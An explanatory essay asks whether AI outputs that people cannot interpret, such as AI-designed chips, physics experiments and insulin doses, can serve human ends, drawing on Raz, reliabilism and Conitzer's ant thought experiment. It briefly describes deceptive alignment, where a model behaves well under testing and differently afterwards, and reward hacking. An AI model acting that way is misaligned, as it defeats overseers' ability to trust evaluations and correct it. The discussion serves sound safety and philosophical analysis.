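# Can AI outputs that people cannot interpret serve human ends?

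## What people may be unable to interpret

An AI output, such as a proof, design, plan or score, is uninterpretable if the people using it cannot follow its content or the grounds for it, even with reasonable effort. Some uninterpretable outputs already work well. The question is whether people who rely on them can have good reason to think the outputs serve human purposes, and when they need an explanation first.

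People may be unable to interpret the layout of a wireless chip designed by AI. Engineers usually build a chip from circuits they already know. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead specifies the performance it wants, and a deep-learning system searches for a layout that delivers it. Princeton University (2025) describes the layouts as defying intuition while outperforming traditional chips. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. An engineer can measure what such a chip does without knowing why its layout works.

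### Opaque processes

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. Software turns the input (an image, a sentence, a loan application) into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values, called parameters or weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's numbers become the output. Training sets the parameters automatically. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over a large body of data, adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

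A designer can print out every parameter and still be unable to explain why one applicant got a bad score. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, imagines looking at neuron 456 and finding the number 0.42. The number means nothing to a reader because it combines many earlier values that no longer stood for any word or colour. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds that parameters interact non-linearly, which makes it almost impossible to predict the effect of changing one, and that what a network has learned about the world often does not map neatly onto individual parameters. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the training procedure is transparent enough for students to program it in a first course. Yet designers with full access to the procedure may not understand how the network learns over millions of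 steps, even though the rule for each step is simple. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this condition learning opacity.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that even with specialised tools, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. The techniques that aim to explain a model's workings need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. As a result, the report says, nobody can yet give a robust quantitative assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical reliability threshold.

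In 2004, before deep learning took off, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called computer simulations epistemically opaque because most of their steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). Under his more exact 2009 definition, which Zednik applies to machine learning, a process is opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. Zednik takes an element to be something like a step in the process, and a relevant one to be a step that X could cite to explain another step or the output. Humphreys also defined *essential* opacity, where X could not come to know those elements. This limit is practical and depends on X's time, money and computing power. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, ties opacity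 to whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in time.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that Humphreys's definition of opacity is too narrow. He agrees that simulations contain too many computations for a person to follow, but thinks this is only part of what makes them opaque. Neural networks seem to support his view, since a designer can recompute any single step but would still be unable to explain what the steps do together.

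### Three conditions that get confused

Opacity is a property of the process that produces an output. People may understand an output without being able to follow how the system reached it, and they may also follow the process without understanding the output.

Sometimes people can interpret an AI system's output but not the process that produced it. Zednik gives the example of a system that assesses loan risk. A learning algorithm correlates earlier applicants' income, age and home address with whether they repaid, and the trained system then estimates the risk for a new applicant. A clerk who reads a high estimate knows what it means but does not know why this applicant received it, and perhaps no one else at the bank does either.

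In other cases people cannot follow the output itself. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted a better version of LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. His team gave a design program the available components and let it combine them. The results were "really not comprehensible by people", he says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. Even after the team had cleaned up one design, Adhikari would have called it ridiculous if a student had brought it to him, but it was clearly effective. A proof could also be too long or too strange for any mathematician to understand.

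People can understand the process that produces such a design even when they can't interpret the design itself. Mario Krenn, who created the software that Adhikari's team used, also has a program called PyTheus for experiments in quantum optics. It represents an experiment as a graph, computes how far the graph's result is from the one the researchers asked for, and adjusts the graph until the two match. Everyone involved knew this rule, but when Krenn's student Soren Arlt applied the program to entanglement swapping, a way of linking two particles that have never interacted, the resulting layout looked so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it must be wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it would work, and in December 2024 a team in China built it and confirmed that it worked.

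Matthew Carter names this second condition in *The Legibility Problem* (2026). Carter, a computational biologist, worries that AI systems will produce scientific knowledge that people cannot understand. He distinguishes this worry from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to find out what happens inside a network. Legibility in this sense is how easily a person can follow and check an output, and Carter notes that it comes in degrees.

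The remaining condition is that the output rests on a distinction for which people have no concept. Demichelis recounts how an image classifier equated snowy landscapes with wolves, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. People could diagnose the fault because they already had the concept of snow. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes how researchers can lack the concept they need. Networks turn data into embeddings, lists of numbers that serve as machine-made features, and some of these may track magnitudes with no clear meaning for scientists in the field. If a classifier sorted galaxies into two groups by such a feature, an astronomer could read the label on every galaxy but could not say, in the terms of astronomy, how the groups differ.

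A remedy for one condition may do nothing for another. A rejected borrower would learn a good deal from a faithful account of how the network reached the score. A complete log of the design program's adjustments might not have helped Adhikari's team understand why the detector worked. The astronomer has no account in existing vocabulary to draw on, so someone would have to teach her a new concept.

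### "Nobody can follow it yet" and "nobody could"

Adhikari's team eventually understood the detector after months of effort, so the design had been incomprehensible only to certain people at a certain time. The program had added a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector to circulate light before it leaves the arms. The design probably uses theoretical principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Adhikari thinks LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive from the start if the idea had been available during its construction.

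How easily people can interpret an output also depends on its form. According to Live Science's *AI designs quantum physics experiments beyond what any human has conceived*, Krenn and his colleagues needed days or even weeks to make sense of what the program MELVIN produced. The same physicists could interpret the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately.

People also differ in what they can interpret. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adopts the sociologist Jenna Burrell's point that opacity can come from users as well as systems. Some people lack the training to read a model, while others have the training but face more connections than anyone could work through. Even competent readers need different explanations. Zednik's bank clerk needs to know what the inputs and the risk figure stand for, while the engineer who maintains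 the system needs to know which internal variables to change.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes an anonymous researcher at a leading AI company who thinks there could be outputs that no human would ever follow. The researcher describes a milestone at which a system achieves feats "simply beyond our comprehension" and even its best attempt to explain them would fail, just as an explanation of today's language models would fail with a 10-year-old. But a 10-year-old can grow up and learn how language models work. The analogy gives no reason to think that adults lack comparable room to grow, so it doesn't show that people would never understand such feats.

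The physics cases suggest that some outputs people cannot interpret yet will become interpretable with more work. But these cases may be unrepresentative, because physicists are more likely to report a strange design they finally understood than one they gave up on. Interpretation also takes time, and one detector design took a team of specialists months. If programs produce designs faster than specialists can study them, most will go unread, even though a determined team could have understood any one of them. This is close to what Carter fears most, that discoveries will be lost in more output than any institution can parse. Even when people could understand an output by next spring, it is in effect uninterpretable to someone who has to decide this week.

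### Explanation, justification and understanding

People who ask for "an explanation" often want one of three things. An explanation in the strict sense is an account of why a system produced the output it did. A justification consists of good reasons for accepting or acting on the output, whether or not those reasons produced it. Understanding means grasping why something is true well enough to use, extend or question it.

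Metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, shows how much these can differ. *Metformin Induces Changes in Sphingosine-1-Phosphate-Related Signaling in Diabetic Mice Brain* recounts that doctors in Europe have prescribed it since 1957, and that it won worldwide recognition after the UK Prospective Diabetes Study reported how intensive glucose control with the drug affected complications in overweight patients. *Controversial effects of metformin on human physiology and pathophysiology* puts the number of people who now take it each year at more than 150 million. A large trial and decades of lowered blood sugar justify its use.

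The explanation of how metformin works has been much less stable. *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control* (Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) traces its history. Before the 1990s, researchers thought the drug mainly made tissues use more glucose. Later they thought it reduced glucose production in the liver by blocking complex I, a large group of proteins that helps cells produce energy. That account failed because blocking complex I takes a concentration of the drug that patients on normal doses reach only in the gut. Sebo and colleagues therefore studied the gut, using mice bred to carry a yeast enzyme in the gut lining that bypasses complex I. In those mice, metformin no longer drove glucose into the gut. They conclude that the drug works by turning the intestine into a sink for excess sugar. The question may still be open,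 since the experiments used male mice, with supporting data on human metabolism, and *Genetic Variants Involved in Metformin Pharmacokinetics in the Chilean Population*, also from 2026, still lists several rival hypotheses.

Doctors kept prescribing metformin throughout, and they were right to, because their reasons had never depended on the liver account. But understanding how the drug works would help them in ways that its record of use cannot. If Sebo and colleagues are correct, their mechanism also explains the effect of berberine, an unrelated compound that people take for diabetes, and why metformin can hide tumours on certain scans (the gut absorbs the sugar-like tracer). The record also covers only metformin itself. Phenformin, a close chemical relative, lowers glucose by the same route, but its clinical use ended because of the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid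 in the blood.

An explanation can also fail to justify the output. If the classifier returned "wolf" because there was snow in the picture, the snow explains the answer well, but it is also a good reason to ignore the answer.

The metformin example may not carry over fully to AI. Anyone with a glucose meter can see the drug's effect, so the case is much more like the loan score than the detector or the galaxies. Carter adds that metformin came from a long series of experiments by people, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials, and that AI-generated science may not follow that pattern.

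### The dispute

Some people hold that we cannot know an output serves us unless we can interpret it. Carter writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". Barez and colleagues raise a similar worry about safety. Developers judge models largely by their behaviour, but behavioural checks are weak against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers want during training and testing and differently afterwards. Such a model would produce the same good test results as one that is not deceptive.

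The other side answers that people constantly rely on things they do not understand, often with good reason. They cite metformin and also chess, an example that comes from Carter himself. Grandmasters have become stronger by studying the lines of engines whose play they cannot fully understand. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that opacity, which Humphreys had identified without offering a solution, can coexist with some form of knowledge if the process is reliable.

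Taken literally, Carter's sentence is too strong. A team could have built the detector with the extra ring before anyone knew what the ring was for. The group in China needed a layout it could assemble, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing how an algorithm found it. A builder only has to be able to read the instructions. Carter's remark that legibility is a matter of degree allows for this.

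But a weaker version of his claim still holds: someone has to be able to tell whether the output did what people wanted. The other side's favourite examples all pass that test easily, since people can see who won a chess game or read the number on a glucose meter. The sceptics' case is much stronger where no such result exists, where it arrives too late to act on, or where the measurement no longer reflects the purpose it was meant to serve.

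## What it means for an AI system to serve human ends

Whether an AI output serves people's ends depends on what counts as their ends. These could be the goals they specified, the goals they have good reason to pursue, what they would choose if they understood their options, or what they can continue to endorse as they watch it happen. These accounts differ on whether people must be able to interpret an output for it to serve them.

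### Achieving a stated goal

On the simplest account, an AI system is an instrument. It serves people if it achieves the goal they specify, even if nobody interprets its output. The Princeton chips serve their designers in this sense.

The instrument account, on which an output serves human ends if it achieves a stated goal, works as long as that goal covers everything people care about. Suppose a group asks an AI to design a chip and specifies its speed and power consumption, but forgets to say that it must survive a hot summer. A chip that meets both specifications but fails in the heat has still achieved the stated goal. An engineer might have spotted the weakness in a conventional layout because she knows what each part is for. If no one can interpret the layout, people discover the omission only when someone thinks to test for heat or the chip fails. Interpreting an output is one way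 people discover what they forgot to ask for, and the instrument account doesn't include it.

Researchers have several names for the gap between the goal people specify and what they want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The King Midas problem is named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Specifying goals more carefully helps, but people can list only the considerations that occur to them, and a design that nobody can interpret may well depend on considerations they missed.

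### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act better on reasons they already have. These include reasons they never stated or noticed, so legitimacy does not depend on how well they worded their goals.

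Raz was thinking mainly of governments, but his account carries over fairly naturally to an AI adviser. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) quotes a passage in which he compares following an authority to taking advice or using a technical device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical ones, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something. An AI adviser is more like the doctor. Even if nobody thinks it has a right to be obeyed, we can still use Raz's conditions to test whether following its advice serves the person who follows it.

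Imagine a woman with diabetes who uses an AI system that tells her how much insulin to inject before each meal. She can read the dose, but neither she nor her doctor can follow how the system arrived at it.

Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The woman's reasons include staying well, avoiding dangerous drops in blood sugar and being able to eat with her family. A system that adjusted its doses to save her insurer money would fail this condition.

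Under the normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she would probably act better on her own reasons by accepting that authority's directives as binding than by deciding for herself. An AI system that sets a woman's doses meets this test if she does better with its doses than with her own calculations.

According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the reasons it was meant to take into account, rather than being weighed alongside them. If a system recommends an insulin dose that already allows for the pasta a woman is about to eat, and she adds two units because of the pasta, she counts it twice. But if she has just been sick and the system doesn't know, the recommended dose gives her no reason to ignore that.

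Under the independence condition, there are also matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. One plausible example is whether to accept slightly worse blood sugar control in exchange for a less regimented life.

The woman doesn't need to understand the system's grounds for any of this. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates the point with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Members can learn from the rule what to do, but not what is good about doing it. Raz called such reasons opaque and thought they could still bind people, because the board is better placed than each member to weigh the considerations behind the rule. Kirby notes that Raz also distinguished conforming to a reason, which is doing what it supports, from complying with it, which requires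 understanding the reason and acting because of it. An authority only has to get people to conform. In a draft on reason and normativity, Raz argues that automatic processes that bypass reasoning, such as hunger, are often the best way to get people to do what they have reason to do.

Raz's account does require people to interpret what an output tells them to do, but not why. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law, lists two practical requirements in his account: an authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to identify their content without weighing the reasons behind them. "Six units" easily meets both. A plan that the woman could not translate into any action would give her nothing to follow.

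The dependence thesis is harder to reconcile with opacity. Blood sugar readings show whether the doses work, but not what the system based them on. Kirby describes the thesis as requiring the authority itself to try to weigh people's reasons, and it is unclear whether a network that turns readings into doses tries to do anything. A more modest version would require that its developers trained it to promote her health rather than someone else's profit. This matters even while the doses are good, since a system with other aims may serve her only as long as those aims happen to coincide with hers.

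### Knowing that an adviser is a good one

Nothing so far requires the woman to know that the system meets Raz's conditions. In 2006 Raz added that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". If people cannot form trustworthy beliefs about who meets the conditions, he argued, they will follow the right authorities only by luck. Legitimacy is knowable in this sense if a reasonable inquiry would reveal it, and more important matters call for more extensive inquiry.

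Kirby doubts that Raz can keep this requirement. People can act reliably on their reasons without any belief about legitimacy, for instance because they fear punishment. Kirby therefore suggests that Raz must also have wanted people to use authority as a method of their own. That fits Raz's claim that a person who follows an authority remains self-reliant, because she uses her own judgement to decide whom to follow. But elsewhere Raz defended perfectionist government, which acts on a view of what makes a life good. He held that such a government, if its view is true, has authority even over citizens who reject the view and would still reject it after careful inquiry. Those citizens cannot meet the requirement, so Raz must either keep it and deny that the government has authority over them, or drop it and accept that authority can conflict with acting on one's own judgement.

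Kirby considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is Raz's occasional claim that people of normal capacities could see the justification "in principle". Kirby asks us to suppose that Robert Nozick's libertarianism is true and that his opponent John Rawls studied it carefully and remained unconvinced. We could say that Rawls would have agreed if he had held different beliefs, but that amounts to saying he would have agreed if he had been someone else. By the same reasoning, Kirby's dog might accept Nozick's theory if it were a libertarian philosopher. Another option is that governments have authority only over those who accept them and may merely coerce the rest. Then the state could restrain a dissenter but could not punish him for breaking the law, because the law never bound him.

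The choice is much easier with an AI adviser. Raz wanted governments to have authority over people who reject them partly because governments need to control some of those people, such as Nazis. An adviser doesn't need to control anyone, and the woman can stop using it, so requiring that she have good grounds for trusting it does little harm. A bank or a state that imposes an AI system's decisions on people is more like Raz's government, and it may also owe them an explanation.

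Placani doubts that people could meet the requirement even if Raz kept it. One of her arguments relies on the difference between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. If a person would do better by treating an authority's directives as binding, she has a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, but not thereby a reason to believe that it is. This argument seems weak, at least when applied to advisers. On Raz's view, whether a person would do better is a matter of fact, so she can have evidence about it. The woman with diabetes would also lose little if she merely accepted the system as a guide.

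Placani's other arguments are more serious. Raz conceded that people sometimes cannot compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it themselves, and that there is then no settled answer about whether they are subject to the authority. He also never fully explained what it means to conform better to "right reason", and people with different values will judge it differently. The pre-emption thesis makes this worse, because someone who sets her own reasons aside may no longer be able to judge whether the directives serve them. The woman can largely ignore these difficulties because her glucose meter gives her a test that doesn't depend on her own calculations. A government that asked an AI system to plan its economy would have to face them, because its citizens disagree about what a better economy would be and no measurement can resolve that disagreement.

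Even where the requirement applies in full, it is a requirement to know something about the system. The woman needs to be able to find out that its doses, taken together, serve her better than her own would, but she doesn't need to know why it chose six units tonight. She doesn't have to run the inquiry alone, either. Raz allowed that people who cannot fully understand a justification may still come to realise that it is sound, relying in part on testimony, as everyone does for most beliefs. A clinical trial or a regulator's approval could therefore be enough. She would then know only about the system that the trial examined, used on people like her, so she might have to inquire again after a software update or if she became pregnant. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends a track-record argument from human experts to AI, which would suggest that she should replace her own reasons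 with the system's. Whether she should is a further question about dependence.

### What people would want if they understood

Raz thought there were facts about the reasons people really have, independent of what anyone believes. People who doubt this can try to define service by preferences instead. But people often want things only because they are misinformed, so ideal-adviser theories in moral philosophy hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want for her as she actually is. For example, a fully informed version of a tourist would not need a map but would want the actual tourist to carry one.

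In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agree.

On this account, an output can serve people who cannot interpret it, as long as idealised versions of them would approve. This may be too permissive, because if nobody can follow an output, nobody can check what better-informed people would say about it. They have to trust the system's estimate of their idealised wishes, which is another output they cannot interpret.

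There may also be no fact to estimate about what someone would want concerning an option she cannot conceive. To ask the question, we have to imagine her changed until she can conceive it. This makes sense when the change is small. We can ask what a patient would decide about an operation after a month of reading, and patients who have done the reading provide some evidence. Larger changes can happen in more than one way. Someone who studied economics and then biology might end up with different priorities than if she had studied them in the other order, and nothing about the original person would show which priorities count as hers. Kirby's dog is the extreme case. What the dog would want if it were a philosopher is a fact about some philosopher, and it is hard to see why that fact should matter to the dog.

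A defender can limit the account to cases where every reasonable route leads to the same wish, much as Yudkowsky's proposal would have an AI act only where wishes agree. But the account then gives no guidance about the remaining options, which may include most of those that only a far more capable system could think of.

### Keeping people in charge

A system could satisfy any of these accounts even if the people it serves had no say in what it does. Many philosophers think these accounts therefore leave out something essential about politics. Raz discusses the complaint that his account overlooks the special bond between rulers and ruled that legitimate political authority needs. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democracy legitimate. The corresponding view about AI is that a system serves people's ends only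 if they can endorse, question and revise what it does for them.

How much of an AI's output people would have to interpret depends on how strictly we require them to judge for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Robert Paul Wolff's argument that every rational person has a duty to act on her own moral assessment in each case, so she may never obey a command without regard to its merits. Someone who applied a similar standard to AI could not act on any output whose merits she couldn't judge.

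The encyclopedia also describes Anna Stilz's more moderate view, that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their judgements and priorities. Without such institutions, large parts of their lives can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp. People have to affirm the procedures and values that structure the community, but they don't have to consent to each decision. For AI, this would mean that people understand what a system is for, can see how it affects their lives and can change its course, though they would not have to understand every proof or dose. This is still much more demanding than Raz's view, because a trial can show people that a system works without giving them any power to redirect it.

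The main objection is that people would forgo large benefits. If a system could stop an epidemic only by means that nobody understands, a rule that people must be able to question those means would let people die. Theories that base government on consent face the same problem when a few people perversely withhold it. Stilz replies that institutions may override people who refuse to acknowledge basic justice. But the encyclopedia points out that this may leave her account with little to add, because if people can reasonably object to an institution only when it does its job badly, we could just ask whether it does its job. To avoid this, defenders of self-government have to say that people may sometimes turn down a better result because they would rather decide for themselves.

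They also reply, more practically, that people can correct a goal they specified badly only if they can still question and revise what the system does. Keeping that power means forgoing some benefit, but it protects against such mistakes and may be worthwhile where a mistake would be permanent. How much benefit people forgo depends on how much good lies beyond what they can understand.

### Humans who serve ants

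In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, considers superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is to people roughly as people are to ants. Such an AI would have options that no person could imagine, so no one can give an example. Conitzer therefore offers a thought experiment in which ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and he writes short memoirs for these humans. The humans do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what we would consider good for ants. Conitzer assumes that each form of alignment is technically possible and asks only whether it would be desirable.

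In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They do this better than ants, but they only do the kinds of tasks the ants know to ask for, so they never develop science. When a disease kills the ants in large numbers, the humans have no idea what to do.

The humans in the second memoir are free to do whatever they like, and killing anteaters satisfies them. They end up covering much of the land with anteater farms and releasing anteaters right next to ant colonies so that they can spear the animals. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants before it is speared. If the ants understood, they would rather have no humans at all. This is reward hacking, but whereas people who hear about an AI system that turns everything into paperclips can see that they should have expected it, Conitzer's ants could not have anticipated the farms, and nobody could explain the farms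 to them afterwards.

In the next three memoirs, the humans are restricted in ways that might prevent this. In the third, they may study the world in their spare time but must act as they always have. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies but carry on with their old work, which shrinks as the colonies die. In the fourth, they may only inform the ants, much as some researchers propose to build AI that answers questions without acting in the world. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease. In the fifth, they may act on their theories as long as the ants can recognise the actions. They lead infected ants away from the colony, which helps for a while. But the ants could not recognise the use of an antifungal, so many colonies still collapse.

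In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill. They guard against new diseases and meteorites, fill laboratories on Mars and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun changes. A whole universe of humans works to protect one species that doesn't know what a planet is. The ants are very safe, but they can never spread to other planets, which they might have liked to do, because that would require slightly different ant hills. Conitzer also doubts that what may be modified can be neatly separated from what may not, or that the sacred concepts always match anything real. For example, people may care about what happens to ghosts, which puts an AI system that knows there are no ghosts in a difficult position.

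The last memoir is by an engineer working under the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. After some controversy, the Council has decided that they would like to send some ants away at close to the speed of light, so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. This approach puts no option off limits, including those that ants cannot understand. But Conitzer is not sure that the Council's question has a meaning, because ants who could comprehend such options would have to be different from what they are. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

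### Whether the pessimism follows

Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory form of alignment in these stories. He expects readers to become more pessimistic about whether any sensible form exists, at least one that leaves people some control over their future without severely hampering the AI. He admits he may have missed something.

The memoirs support the claim that no option is completely satisfactory, but complete satisfaction is a high standard. Humans who lead infected ants away from the colony do less than they could but still leave the ants better off than they would have been without help. Conitzer allows that people might settle for something like this, as long as they acknowledge what they give up. Most of the memoirs show a choice between losing benefits and losing control, and people make such choices all the time.

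Some of the restrictions also look stricter than they need to be. The ants lose the antifungal because they must recognise each action. A rule requiring them to recognise only the effects would have permitted it, since ants can presumably tell when fewer of them are dying. Doctors used metformin on the same basis. But the anteater farms show how such a rule can go wrong, since ants also recognise and approve of a dead anteater. The rule works only if the ants can observe all the effects that matter to them.

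People also have an advantage over Conitzer's ants because they know there may be options they cannot conceive. Conitzer's paper, for example, describes the problem in ordinary English. Knowing this lets people give instructions about things they cannot imagine, such as "do nothing that we could not later undo". Such instructions might still fail, as the sacred ant hill does, if the situation no longer fits the concept of undoing something.

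Finally, people can learn. Adhikari's team eventually understood its detector, whereas the ants could never have understood fungi, however long they had. Conitzer takes the possibility that people will learn seriously, but sees no reason to be confident that they can eventually understand everything important. He notes that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, they have made little progress towards a good intuitive grasp of it. But they can tell that the theory works, because they can test its predictions and build devices that depend on it, even though many would say that they don't really understand why the world is like that.

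Conitzer thinks we might feel more comfortable about leaving things to a superintelligent system if there are facts about right and wrong, as moral realism holds, because the system would be more likely than people to discover them. But he notes that the right thing to do might turn out to be letting humanity gradually go extinct and filling the universe with lizards, in which case a system that did the right thing would not serve human ends.

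If AI really does come to exceed us as far as we exceed ants, his pessimism seems mostly right. But Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers implicitly assume a smaller gap, even when they talk about superintelligence. They may think that AI will exceed people in every area but not by much, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions with enough effort and help. They may worry about AI that imitates people very well without deep understanding and is dangerous because of its speed and scale. They may be trying to stop a system that is not itself superintelligent from building one that is, or at least to make it decide responsibly. Or they may imagine a system that is vastly more intelligent than people but has no idea what it is like to be one, and would still need to learn this from us.

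He thinks AI that is far superior to people in only some respects is more realistic than AI that is slightly superior in every respect. Such an AI might, for example, surpass people at engineering and suddenly release an organism that kills them all, while still understanding the world less well than they do in other ways. This could be just as deadly as the ant scenario, but it is a different problem. People know they don't want to die of an engineered disease and can say so in advance, but they might not be able to tell from an organism's design that it would kill them.

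## Relying on a record of good results

One obvious reason for the woman to trust her insulin adviser is that its doses keep working. That can be enough according to reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer has no idea how the process works. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

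Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, which they set out in *Grounds for trust*, applies this to computer simulations. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman's believer doesn't need any grounds for thinking that the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek think this ignores much of what scientists do all day, so they add that anyone who calls a simulation reliable should be able to say why. They discuss four kinds of grounds:

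- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis looks at whether models built in different ways agree.
- Techniques bring with them a history of earlier successes and failures.
- Experts can judge the assumptions and say what range of results is plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, though climate scientists have to lean on it because they have little data for validation.

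To illustrate robustness, Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic. One tracked individual Italians, and the other tracked flows of people between regions. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10% on how much of the population it would affect. A health ministry would therefore have better grounds for trusting the predicted peak date than the predicted size. Durán and Formanek admit that the grounds for trusting a result also need to be reliable, and that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

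Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He now sorts the indicators of reliability into technical performance, the connection between a system's categories and the relevant science, and the verdict of the communities that test, replicate and argue about its results. He thinks technical performance is not enough, and gives the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photos to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found a real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe its outputs, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network was given only faces.

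This is awkward for a reliabilist, because if a reliable process is one that is right most of the time, a classifier that is right about 95% of the time would seem to qualify. Durán can answer that reliability is a propensity, meaning how the system would perform across all relevant cases, and that one collection of photos is poor evidence of that. He doubts that the classifier would score as well on a larger and more varied set. But his answer also requires people to interpret the system well enough to judge whether its categories make sense. They can do this for the Princeton chips, which engineers judge by speed and power, but not for a classifier that sorts galaxies by a feature unknown to astronomy. They would have to rely on that classifier's measured performance and on what other astronomers thought of it. Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than a good record, but an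 output can be so strange that a record is most of what people have.

### Tested accuracy in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine already relies more on tested results than on explanations, and that it should. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because engineers know most of the relevant causes, but doctors usually lack that knowledge. As with metformin, they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

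Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped the trial early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, despite the theories behind them. London concludes that careful tests in medicine are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain their results.

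When doctors adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, they too draw on associations that nobody else can inspect. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate how well they predict and undervalue statistical methods, despite robust evidence that these methods often do better. If a hospital rejects a more accurate system because nobody can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed as a result.

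London asks for more than accuracy. He wants regulators to approve a system for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would first test it on varied data and then compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

This seems right as an argument against requiring an explanation of everything, but it doesn't settle how much testing is enough. The comparison with drugs is less reassuring on that question, because aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1950, while a developer can replace a neural network overnight.

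### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, we can ask which *p* would make such a record a 5% coincidence:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses without a failure, or about 47,000 uses with one failure.

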